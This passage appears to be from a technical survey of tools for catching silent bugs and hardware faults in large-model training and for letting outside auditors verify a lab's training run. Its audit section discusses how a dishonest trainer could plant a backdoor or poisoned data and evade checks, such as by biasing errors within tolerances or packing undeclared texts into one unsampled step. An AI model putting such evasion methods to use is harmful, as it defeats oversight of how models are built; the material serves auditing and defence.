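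|---|---|
| Two values stay equal | Copies of a weight match across chips |
| One event happens during another | The optimizer's step changes the weights |
| Calls follow a fixed order | The program clears old gradients before the backward pass |
| Calls have matching or distinct arguments | All chips pass the same settings to a communication function |
| An output has certain properties | A data processor returns as many examples as it receives |

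Many rules hold only in some circumstances. TrainCheck therefore looks for a condition that separates the cases where a rule held from those where it failed, and drops the rule if it finds none. It then checks about 100 selected rules during the real training run.

### A rule that exposes BLOOM's bug

BLOOM's training had a fault that such a rule can catch. Tensor parallelism splits a model's large matrices among chips, but each chip keeps a full copy of the small layer-normalization weights, and these copies need identical updates. When DeepSpeed's optimizer clipped gradients (shrank them because their overall size exceeded a limit), it clipped the gradient for the copied weights only on the first chip, so the copies received different updates.

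Suppose two chips each hold a copy of the same weight, equal to 1, with a gradient of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.01, but clipping halves the gradient on only the first chip. After a plain gradient descent update, the first chip's copy is 0.998 and the second's is 0.996, and the gap can keep growing with later updates.

The loss looked normal, and BLOOM's developers found the fault after 10 days, while investigating another error. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

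TrainCheck inferred the relevant rule from a bug-free run on two GPUs with a different optimizer. The candidate rule, that a weight is equal on both GPUs, held for the normalization weights but failed for the split matrices. Failures outnumbered successes by 38 to 1, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this rule. TrainCheck instead compared the properties of the two groups. Both groups were on GPUs, so that property did not distinguish them, but a label in the code showed which weights the software had split. The final rule was that unsplit weights must match across tensor-parallel GPUs.

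In the reproduction, clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck reported the violation in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one value violates the rule. Poolside uses weight hashes to check a similar rule, but engineers wrote that one by hand.

### How reliable the rules are

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors, each within one iteration of the fault taking effect. It identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other eight. Monitors of the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two of the 20. TrainCheck missed a trainer that stopped early because it miscounted its steps, and a function that left some weights out of a checkpoint. It does not track ordinary numbers or a function's temporary variables.

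The tool also helped find six previously unknown bugs in DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's Accelerate. Jiang and colleagues started from open bug reports, so users had already seen the symptoms, but nobody knew the causes. Three of the six made the program crash or stall, so they weren't silent in the sense used here.

On 63 programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had inferred its rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% when it had used two or three. Rules from a less similar program can produce many more false alarms. In one of the six new cases, TrainCheck used rules from a single tutorial and reported 100 violations. Of these, 52 pointed to the bug, an optimizer that held the wrong set of weights. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as violations reported because the program never called a function its model did not use.

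Nondeterminism hardly affects these rules. Chips can add up their gradients in any order, and the copies of a weight will still match as long as every chip receives the same total. Rules about function calls involve no arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues found that exact rules work if the tool checks individual weights and calls rather than the loss, although they had expected to need statistical ones.

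The method assumes that the example programs are correct and resemble the real job. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the 18 errors that TrainCheck could detect. Rules from two other configurations of the same program caught 91% of them on average, while rules from five randomly chosen tutorials caught 76%. One of the errors involved a mixture of experts, which only one of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials used.

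TrainCheck would probably miss the gradient-accumulation bug, because every function ran in its usual order and every chip applied the same wrong update. TrainCheck records only Python code, not what happens inside kernels, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler. It stores tensors as hashes, which show that two values differ but not by how much. For realistic models, checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%.

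### Proving that a plan is correct

Matching copies don't show that a divided model calculates the right thing. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, described a tool that proves it for a given execution plan, the list of operations and exchanges that each chip will carry out. If *f* is the undivided model and *g* the divided one, TrainVerify tries to prove that

g(x) = f(x) for every input x

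The proof covers the forward and backward passes and the final gradients. TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and gives the resulting formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make the two versions differ. Suppose the undivided model calculates

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄

and the plan gives two products to each of two chips, which then exchange and add their results. No values can make the answers differ, so the plan passes. If the plan leaves out the exchange, the first chip has only a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The solver can then return a counterexample, such as a₃ = b₃ = 1 with every other value 0, where the correct answer is 1 but the first chip has 0.

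The symbols stand for real numbers, which have unlimited precision, so the order of addition makes no difference. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 and 256 + (1 + 1) both equal 258. The comparison needs no tolerance or deterministic kernels, because any mismatch is a mistake in the plan.

A large model has too many values for a solver to handle at once, so TrainVerify cuts both versions into short stages and proves that each stage's outputs match whenever its inputs match. It also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, so a small matrix can represent a large one as long as each sum keeps at least two terms. Lu and colleagues proved that for operations with this regular structure, equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size.

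| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 8,192 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 2,048 | 9 hours |

The proofs ran on a single server with a 32-core processor, so a developer could check a full-scale plan before renting the GPUs. A trial run on a small model can't check the full-scale plan. TrainVerify caught all 14 real bugs that the researchers reproduced, each within a minute, and found new errors in nnScaler, the training framework it works with. In one, the plan split a text among GPUs but did not split the matching table of word positions, so the model would have treated each piece as the start of a text.

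### What the proof leaves out

TrainVerify assumes that each operation matches its mathematical definition. If a matrix-multiplication kernel contains a race or misreads its memory, the training is wrong even though the plan is correct. Lu and colleagues left out kernels and communication libraries because they are complex, change quickly and often depend on vendors' closed code. The proof also does not cover memory buffers, and it cannot detect rounding errors that are large enough to matter.

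TrainVerify reads the plan from nnScaler's internal graph, not from the code that nnScaler then generates for each chip, so it could miss a mistake introduced when that code is generated. It does not work directly with Megatron-LM, where engineers write how work is divided among chips into the code itself. New operations also need handwritten definitions, and writing them for 40 operations took 32 hours.

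TrainVerify uses the undivided model as its specification, so it would not catch a wrong loss formula or a flipped reward in that model. TTrace (now called nnTrace) can have the same limitation, but it does test the real kernels.

Other provers work by rewriting. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies algebraic rules to both versions until it proves their outputs equivalent or no rule helps. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) does the same for models written in different frameworks, and finds the rules it needs as it goes.

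### Why bad chips look like bad code

A correct plan and correct kernels still give wrong results on a chip that miscalculates. Chips have protections such as error-correcting memory, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that faults in unprotected circuits can cause silent data corruption, which triggers no error signal.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as faulty. The faulty machines' errors were usually small, but they could still lead training to different weights and sometimes made the loss spike. The size of the first error poorly predicts the harm, because some errors fade while others bias later updates (*TrainSDC*, 2026). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd,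 Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that corruption can look like harmless numerical noise.

Zheng and colleagues, who studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, describe a crash that looked like a programming mistake but happened because a GPU miscalculated a remainder. The program divided each token's number by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder, which must be smaller than the vocabulary size. The faulty GPU returned a remainder that was too large, so the program crashed when it tried to look up a row that did not exist. The error message pointed to the lookup code, which was correct.

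In another case, engineers restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs but stayed normal in the next two, so they suspected the hardware. In four later runs, the loss spiked at different steps from the first two. This supported their suspicion, because a coding error would typically recur at the same step.

Screening new chips misses most of the faults. Only 25% appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards. Whether a fault appeared also depended on the calculation. Zheng and colleagues used several number formats to test four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication, and all four gave correct results in bfloat16.

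### A cheap sensor and a definitive verifier

Researchers from Tsinghua University and ByteDance built AEGIS to catch these faults during training. It looks for suspicious results with a low-overhead sensor, then confirms them with a slower verifier (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*).

For matrix multiplication, the sensor uses a checksum. If **1** is a column of ones, then

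(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. On the right-hand side, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 on the left-hand side, but the right-hand side still gives 93. The check needs far less arithmetic than the multiplication, but it misses two errors in the same row that cancel out.

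Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip. AEGIS reduces this noise by adding up the float32 results before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. With checksums of the rounded results, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected similarly well. AEGIS also adjusts its tolerance to the recent level of noise. When a difference exceeds the tolerance, the verifier repeats that part of the calculation and compares the bits.

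A second sensor checks results that training software computes in the forward pass, discards, and recomputes in the backward pass. AEGIS takes an XOR fingerprint of the results each time, and any mismatch indicates a fault. The verifier runs while chips would otherwise be idle, waiting for another pipeline stage.

Over 35 million GPU hours of production training, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. It slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The recomputation check caught 12 of the 18, partly because AEGIS applied the checksums to only a sample of operations.

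These figures imply one incident per 1.9 million GPU hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Google's estimate for Gemini is similar, at one every one to two weeks. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta figures that also imply a similar interval. On 16,000 GPUs, hardware failed every 2.78 hours, and silent corruption caused about 1.4% of the failures. The true rate is probably higher, because these counts omit incidents that every check missed. Other tests at ByteDance found one more faulty GPU, which had failed in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

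AEGIS detected all eight machines with known faults, while the vendor's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because all eight had passed stress tests before they entered the cluster. But it shows that passing such tests is weak evidence of a healthy chip.

AEGIS depends on determinism more than TrainCheck does. A kernel that gives different bits on each run would look like a faulty chip, so the protected calculations have to be deterministic. Software bugs can also cause a mismatch, and one alarm came from a framework bug that made a kernel write outside its own memory. Like Meituan's repeated backward pass, the recomputation check compares a chip only with itself, so it misses errors that the chip repeats on every run.

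### Rerunning the step on other hardware

Comparing different chips avoids that weakness. Zheng and colleagues describe SDCHunter, a ByteDance system that starts from a recent checkpoint after something suspicious happens. It divides the cluster into two halves that run the same code on the same data, and compares hashes of the tensors passed between pipeline stages. If it can't tell which half is wrong, it adds a third run on spare machines. Engineers remove the suspect group and resume training within an hour, while SDCHunter compares individual layers to find the faulty GPU.

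| What happens when engineers repeat the step | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every chip gives the same wrong result | The code, data or settings |
| Only one chip gives wrong results, and does so again | That chip |
| Different chips give varying results | A race or a nondeterministic kernel |
| The wrong result never returns | Unclear, since both chip faults and races can be rare |

SDCHunter has found 40 faulty GPUs in production. It detected 91% of artificially injected faults, while monitoring the loss detected 16%. The 40 GPUs may overlap with the 13 that AEGIS found and the faulty machines that OpGuard detected, because ByteDance uses the tools together. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of silent corruption because error correction protects it, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a flipped bit in GPU memory that the error correction had not reported.

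A rerun can fail to separate hardware faults from software bugs if the network or the number of machines changes, because either change can alter the rounding and make healthy machines disagree. In one test, changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did. SDCHunter therefore fixes the order of communication and keeps the original model, data and kernels. ByteDance leaves these deterministic settings on during normal training, and Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01%.

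Rare faults are harder to detect. If a faulty GPU errs in a fraction *p* of replays, engineers need about 3/*p* replays for a 95% chance of seeing an error, or 300 replays if *p* is 1%. The rarest fault that Zheng and colleagues measured appeared in 0.000001% of replays, so the same chance of seeing it would require about 300 million replays. Detailed recording can also hide hardware faults, just as it can hide races, and it reduced the error rate on two faulty GPUs.

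Rerunning also requires at least one healthy copy of the chip. A design flaw in a type of chip could give every copy the same wrong result, and engineers would blame the code. They could repeat the step on another type of chip, but chips of different types often round differently, so the engineers would again need a tolerance when comparing results.

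## Could an outside auditor check a lab's training this way?

ByteDance's engineers can rerun a suspicious step because they have the code, the data and the chips, and they have no reason to deceive themselves. An outside auditor starts without these advantages. The lab may have trained on undeclared data or added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), or it may have made an honest mistake.

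### The declared program and the correct one

An auditor can rerun the program a laboratory declared to check whether the laboratory was honest about what it ran. To learn anything about whether the program is correct, the auditor needs an independent implementation.

*OPEN-1B* describes a bug in an early run of Open-1B, a small language model whose training repeats exactly on several kinds of chip. The 8-bit backward pass of attention returned a gradient of zero for the queries, one of the sets of values that attention calculates for each token. A set of weights grew steadily to compensate, and the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. An auditor who replayed any step of that run with the same code would have got the same zeros, so the results would have matched perfectly. A separately written backward pass would have exposed the bug in one step, because a zero in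 place of the correct gradient gives a relative error of 1.

Gensyn, the company that built Open-1B, also trained the same design in ordinary PyTorch, on the same batches in the same order. The final losses differed by about 0.2, which is 24 times the standard deviation measured for a model with 300 million weights. Gensyn attributes the gap to 8-bit arithmetic, since the PyTorch version used bfloat16. That is plausible, but the comparison changed both the number format and the software, so it can't rule out another bug. A training run with the bfloat16 version that Gensyn has of its own software would help separate the two causes.

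### How Verde settles a dispute

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for customers who pay others to train a model. The customer gives the same program to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power works out which one is wrong.

The providers send the referee cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if any bit of the data changes and that nobody can feasibly forge. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps. The referee then proceeds as follows:

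1. **Find the training step.** Each provider sends hashes of its weights and optimizer state at 20 points, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first mismatch, say between steps 2,400 and 2,800. The providers rerun those 400 steps and send hashes 20 steps apart, then rerun 20 steps and send a hash for each. This identifies a single step that both providers began in the same state and ended in different ones. Each has rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the total.
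2. **Find the operation.** The providers list every operation in that step, from the forward pass to the optimizer's update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs.
3. **Decide who is wrong.** If the providers name different operations, the referee consults the program. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the agreed starting state or to the earlier operation that produced it. Only if the inputs match and the outputs differ does the referee recompute anything, and then only that one operation.

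The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources used to run the model. If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts the honest result. If both cheat in the same way, their results match and there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

In an audit, the lab and the auditor would be the two providers, and a court or regulator could act as referee. The auditor would still have to run the whole training program. A cryptographic proof of correct training would avoid this second run, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training.

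### Making different GPUs agree

Verde works only if two honest providers always get the same bits. Its library, RepOps, achieves this by fixing the order of operations. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the GPU calculate many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, whose results may otherwise vary between chips.

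Arun and colleagues measured the extra time against ordinary PyTorch:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| Same | A100 | 312% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 374% |
| Same | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion weights, with LoRA | A100 | 126% |

These tests used float32 on a single GPU, whereas developers usually train large models in 16-bit formats on many GPUs. Open-1B gives more realistic figures. Gensyn extended RepOps to 48 H100 GPUs and trained on 400 billion tokens. On eight GPUs, ordinary PyTorch was 12 times as fast as the bfloat16 version of RepOps and seven times as fast as the 8-bit version. On all 48, it was only about five times as fast as the 8-bit version, partly because a slow network reduced PyTorch's speed by a larger fraction. Hashing the model's state after every step reduced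 Open-1B's training speed by another 22%.

Part of the overhead comes from supporting different brands of chip. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. It also avoids fused multiply-adds everywhere, and calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides the work. Meituan and DeepSeek made training deterministic with much less overhead, but they needed repeatable results only on their own chips.

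### Recording the rounding choices

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) let each GPU add numbers in its own order. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the resulting differences between GPUs.

Occasionally two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer's GPU calculates 2.4999 and the auditor's calculates 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. If the log shows "down", the auditor rounds 2.5001 down to 2. Following the log would cause errors for results already close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who followed a logged "down" would get 1. The trainer logs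 "ignore" for such results.

The scheme gave exact matches between every pair of three different NVIDIA GPUs, on two small models:

| | ResNet-50, 23 million weights | GPT-2, 117 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Training on small photographs | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Ordinary time per step | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trainer's time | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor's time | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
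| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |

Srivastava and colleagues do not say what precision the ordinary run used. If it also used 64 bits, these times leave out the method's main slowdown, which comes from computing in 64 bits when most training uses 16 or fewer.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. A GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so the log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, logging Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would take about 16 petabytes, and a larger model produces more results to log for each token. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step out of many millions of log entries, but nobody can yet predict which entries will be needed. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across several GPUs to future work.

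With *n* results near a boundary, a dishonest trainer could in principle use the log to choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too small to plant a chosen backdoor, because all of those models still come from the declared data and settings. In their tests, switching GPUs moved the final weights less than a hundredth as far as reordering the data did. They acknowledge that the effect of deliberately chosen rounding needs more study.

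### A precedent from compilers

Computer security faced a similar problem with compilers. A compiler is itself a compiled program. An attacker who alters its executable file, the version that the computer runs, can make it insert hidden code whenever it compiles a login program or a new copy of itself. The attacker can then remove all trace of this from the source code. Ken Thompson publicised the attack in 1984, after trying it on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

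*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect hidden code in a compiler by using a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and *s* its supposed source code. The tester first compiles *s* with the independent compiler to produce a new program, B. A and B contain different instructions because different compilers produced them, but they should behave identically if both faithfully represent *s*. The tester then uses B to compile *s* again. If A faithfully represents *s* and was built by compiling *s* with itself, the result matches A bit for bit. Hidden code in A that is missing from *s* would cause a mismatch.

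Wheeler tried this on the Tiny C Compiler, with GCC as the independent compiler. At first the files differed, although nobody had tampered with them. One cause was a bug in how the Tiny C Compiler handled 8-bit numbers, and the other was two unused bytes that it never set when storing certain constants. Once both were fixed, the files matched exactly. The method therefore needs a reproducible build, in which the same source always gives the same file. Without one, a mismatch could come from tampering, a bug or a harmless difference. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), also applies the method to GCC itself and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

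Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs share mistakes, but Wheeler argues that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same hidden sabotage by accident. Independence therefore protects better against tampering than against honest misunderstandings. Even so, a match proves only that the executable corresponds to the source, which may itself contain bugs or malicious code.

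Training resembles compiling in that it turns code and data into weights that nobody can read. But Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, relies on both compilers giving the source code exactly the same meaning, whereas two training stacks, such as PyTorch and numbat, produce different weights even when neither has been tampered with. An auditor could use the method on the compilers that build a laboratory's training software, but not directly on the weights. Even for the software, the auditor would need the source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for libraries such as cuDNN.

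### What a tolerance lets through

Wheeler considered accepting files that differ in harmless ways, but warned that proving a difference harmless "in the presence of an adversary, is extremely difficult". The same objection applies to numerical tolerances in training. Engineers who test their own software are looking for accidental bugs. Ordinary rounding errors often partly cancel, but a dishonest trainer can make every error point the same way so that they add up.

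Suppose an auditor accepts any update within 0.1% of the expected one. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, random errors of 0.1% would typically add up to only a tenth of one update, but errors that all point in one direction would add up to ten updates towards an undeclared goal. Every step would pass the test, although later training might magnify or undo the change.

Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that defeated proof-of-learning, an earlier audit method that compares stored weights and allows small differences. Researchers still use tolerances because exact matching is demanding. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and sets its tolerance from the variation observed in practice, arguing that bitwise replay is hard to combine with optimized training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a protected part of a processor recompute some training steps. It records the deviations its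 tolerance allows in separate ledgers, and certifies the model only if those deviations stay within set limits. Such limits can stop small deviations from adding up indefinitely, but they must still be wide enough for an honest run to pass.

### What a real audit would need

An exact replay would require a laboratory to hand over, or give supervised access to, nearly everything it used:

| Requirement | Reason |
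|---|---|
| Code, settings and exact software versions | A different library or kernel can change the bits |
| Training data, its order and the random seeds | Each replayed step needs the same batch |
| Checkpoints with the optimizer's records | A replay has to start from the exact state |
| The layout of the run across chips | The layout determines the order in which chips add gradients |
| Comparable chips, or software like RepOps | Different chips may round differently |
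| Computing time | The auditor repeats work that the laboratory has already done |

For Open-1B, Gensyn published all of the data, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. The data order depends only on the seed and the list of files, not on the number of GPUs, so one device can work through the batches of all 48 GPUs in turn and add the gradients in the cluster's order. At Gensyn's measured speeds, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step that took the cluster 28 seconds.

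A frontier run would be much harder to store. If a model with 405 billion weights saved its weights and optimizer records in the same formats as Open-1B, each checkpoint would take about 4 terabytes, and 810 of them would take more than 3 petabytes. Few labs would want to show these checkpoints to outsiders. Srivastava and colleagues note that their scheme works for closed models only if the trainer trusts the auditor with the weights.

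An auditor who uses the same kind of chip as the laboratory can avoid most of RepOps's slowdown. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for software that runs finished models. Each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version and the random seed, and anyone checking the answer must use the same ones. A committee reruns the request and compares the outputs byte for byte, and an operator whose answer fails the committee's vote loses a deposit. This works well while the chips are available, but an audit several years later may need hardware that the laboratory has already replaced.

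An honest lab can also fail an audit that requires exact matches. At the rate Google found with Gemini, faulty hardware would corrupt about 15 steps in a run of 100,000. A lab that didn't repeat suspicious steps at the time would have no replay to show that the errors were accidental. The auditor would need a rule that allows for isolated mismatches without excusing deliberate ones.

### Replaying some steps or all of them

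Rerunning everything catches any departure from the declared program. For Open-1B, it would take one H100 about two and a half years. Replaying 1% of the steps would take about nine days, but it can miss tampering. If an auditor checks each step with probability *p* and the trainer tampers with *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Steps tampered with | Chance of detection when replaying 1% |
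|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

The lab must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check, so it has to commit to its hashes before the auditor chooses. The hashes must also form a chain, showing that each step started from the state in which the previous one ended. Otherwise the lab could swap the weights between two correctly computed steps.

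Sparse checkpoints make sampling less efficient. To check a step midway between two of Open-1B's checkpoints, an auditor has to replay every step since the earlier one, so checking a random 1% of steps could require replaying a large part of the run. Replaying eight complete blocks of 100 steps, chosen at random, would keep the work at 1%. But a trainer who tampered with only one block would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, however many steps in that block they changed.

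*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids this by replaying the sampled steps during training, while the computer still has the necessary state. For every step, the software records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. It replays about 1% of the steps and signs the whole record. An outsider can check the record with little computing power. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

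The method almost always detected added, removed and substituted texts in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But the experiments spread the altered texts evenly over training. One step in the main phase of Open-1B contains 1,152 texts, so a trainer could fit hundreds of undeclared ones into a single step, and an auditor who checked a random 1% of steps would have a 99% chance of missing it. The altered texts might have less effect if the model saw them all at once, so this attack could also be harder to carry out.

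The auditor's small workload also depends on trusting the software that does the replaying and signing, which runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the software's code and assume that the trainer can't forge or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of the uses they propose, but it would be much harder to rely on with a well-funded lab that has a strong motive to cheat.

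### Who would ask for such an audit?

Verde and the rounding logs are for customers who pay for training, EigenAI's operators risk money they have deposited, and Gensyn chose to publish Open-1B's records. The papers on Verde, the rounding logs and Training Witnesses don't identify any law, bill or lab safety framework that requires a developer to allow a replay or an independent reimplementation. They are technical papers, not surveys of regulation, so such a requirement may still exist.
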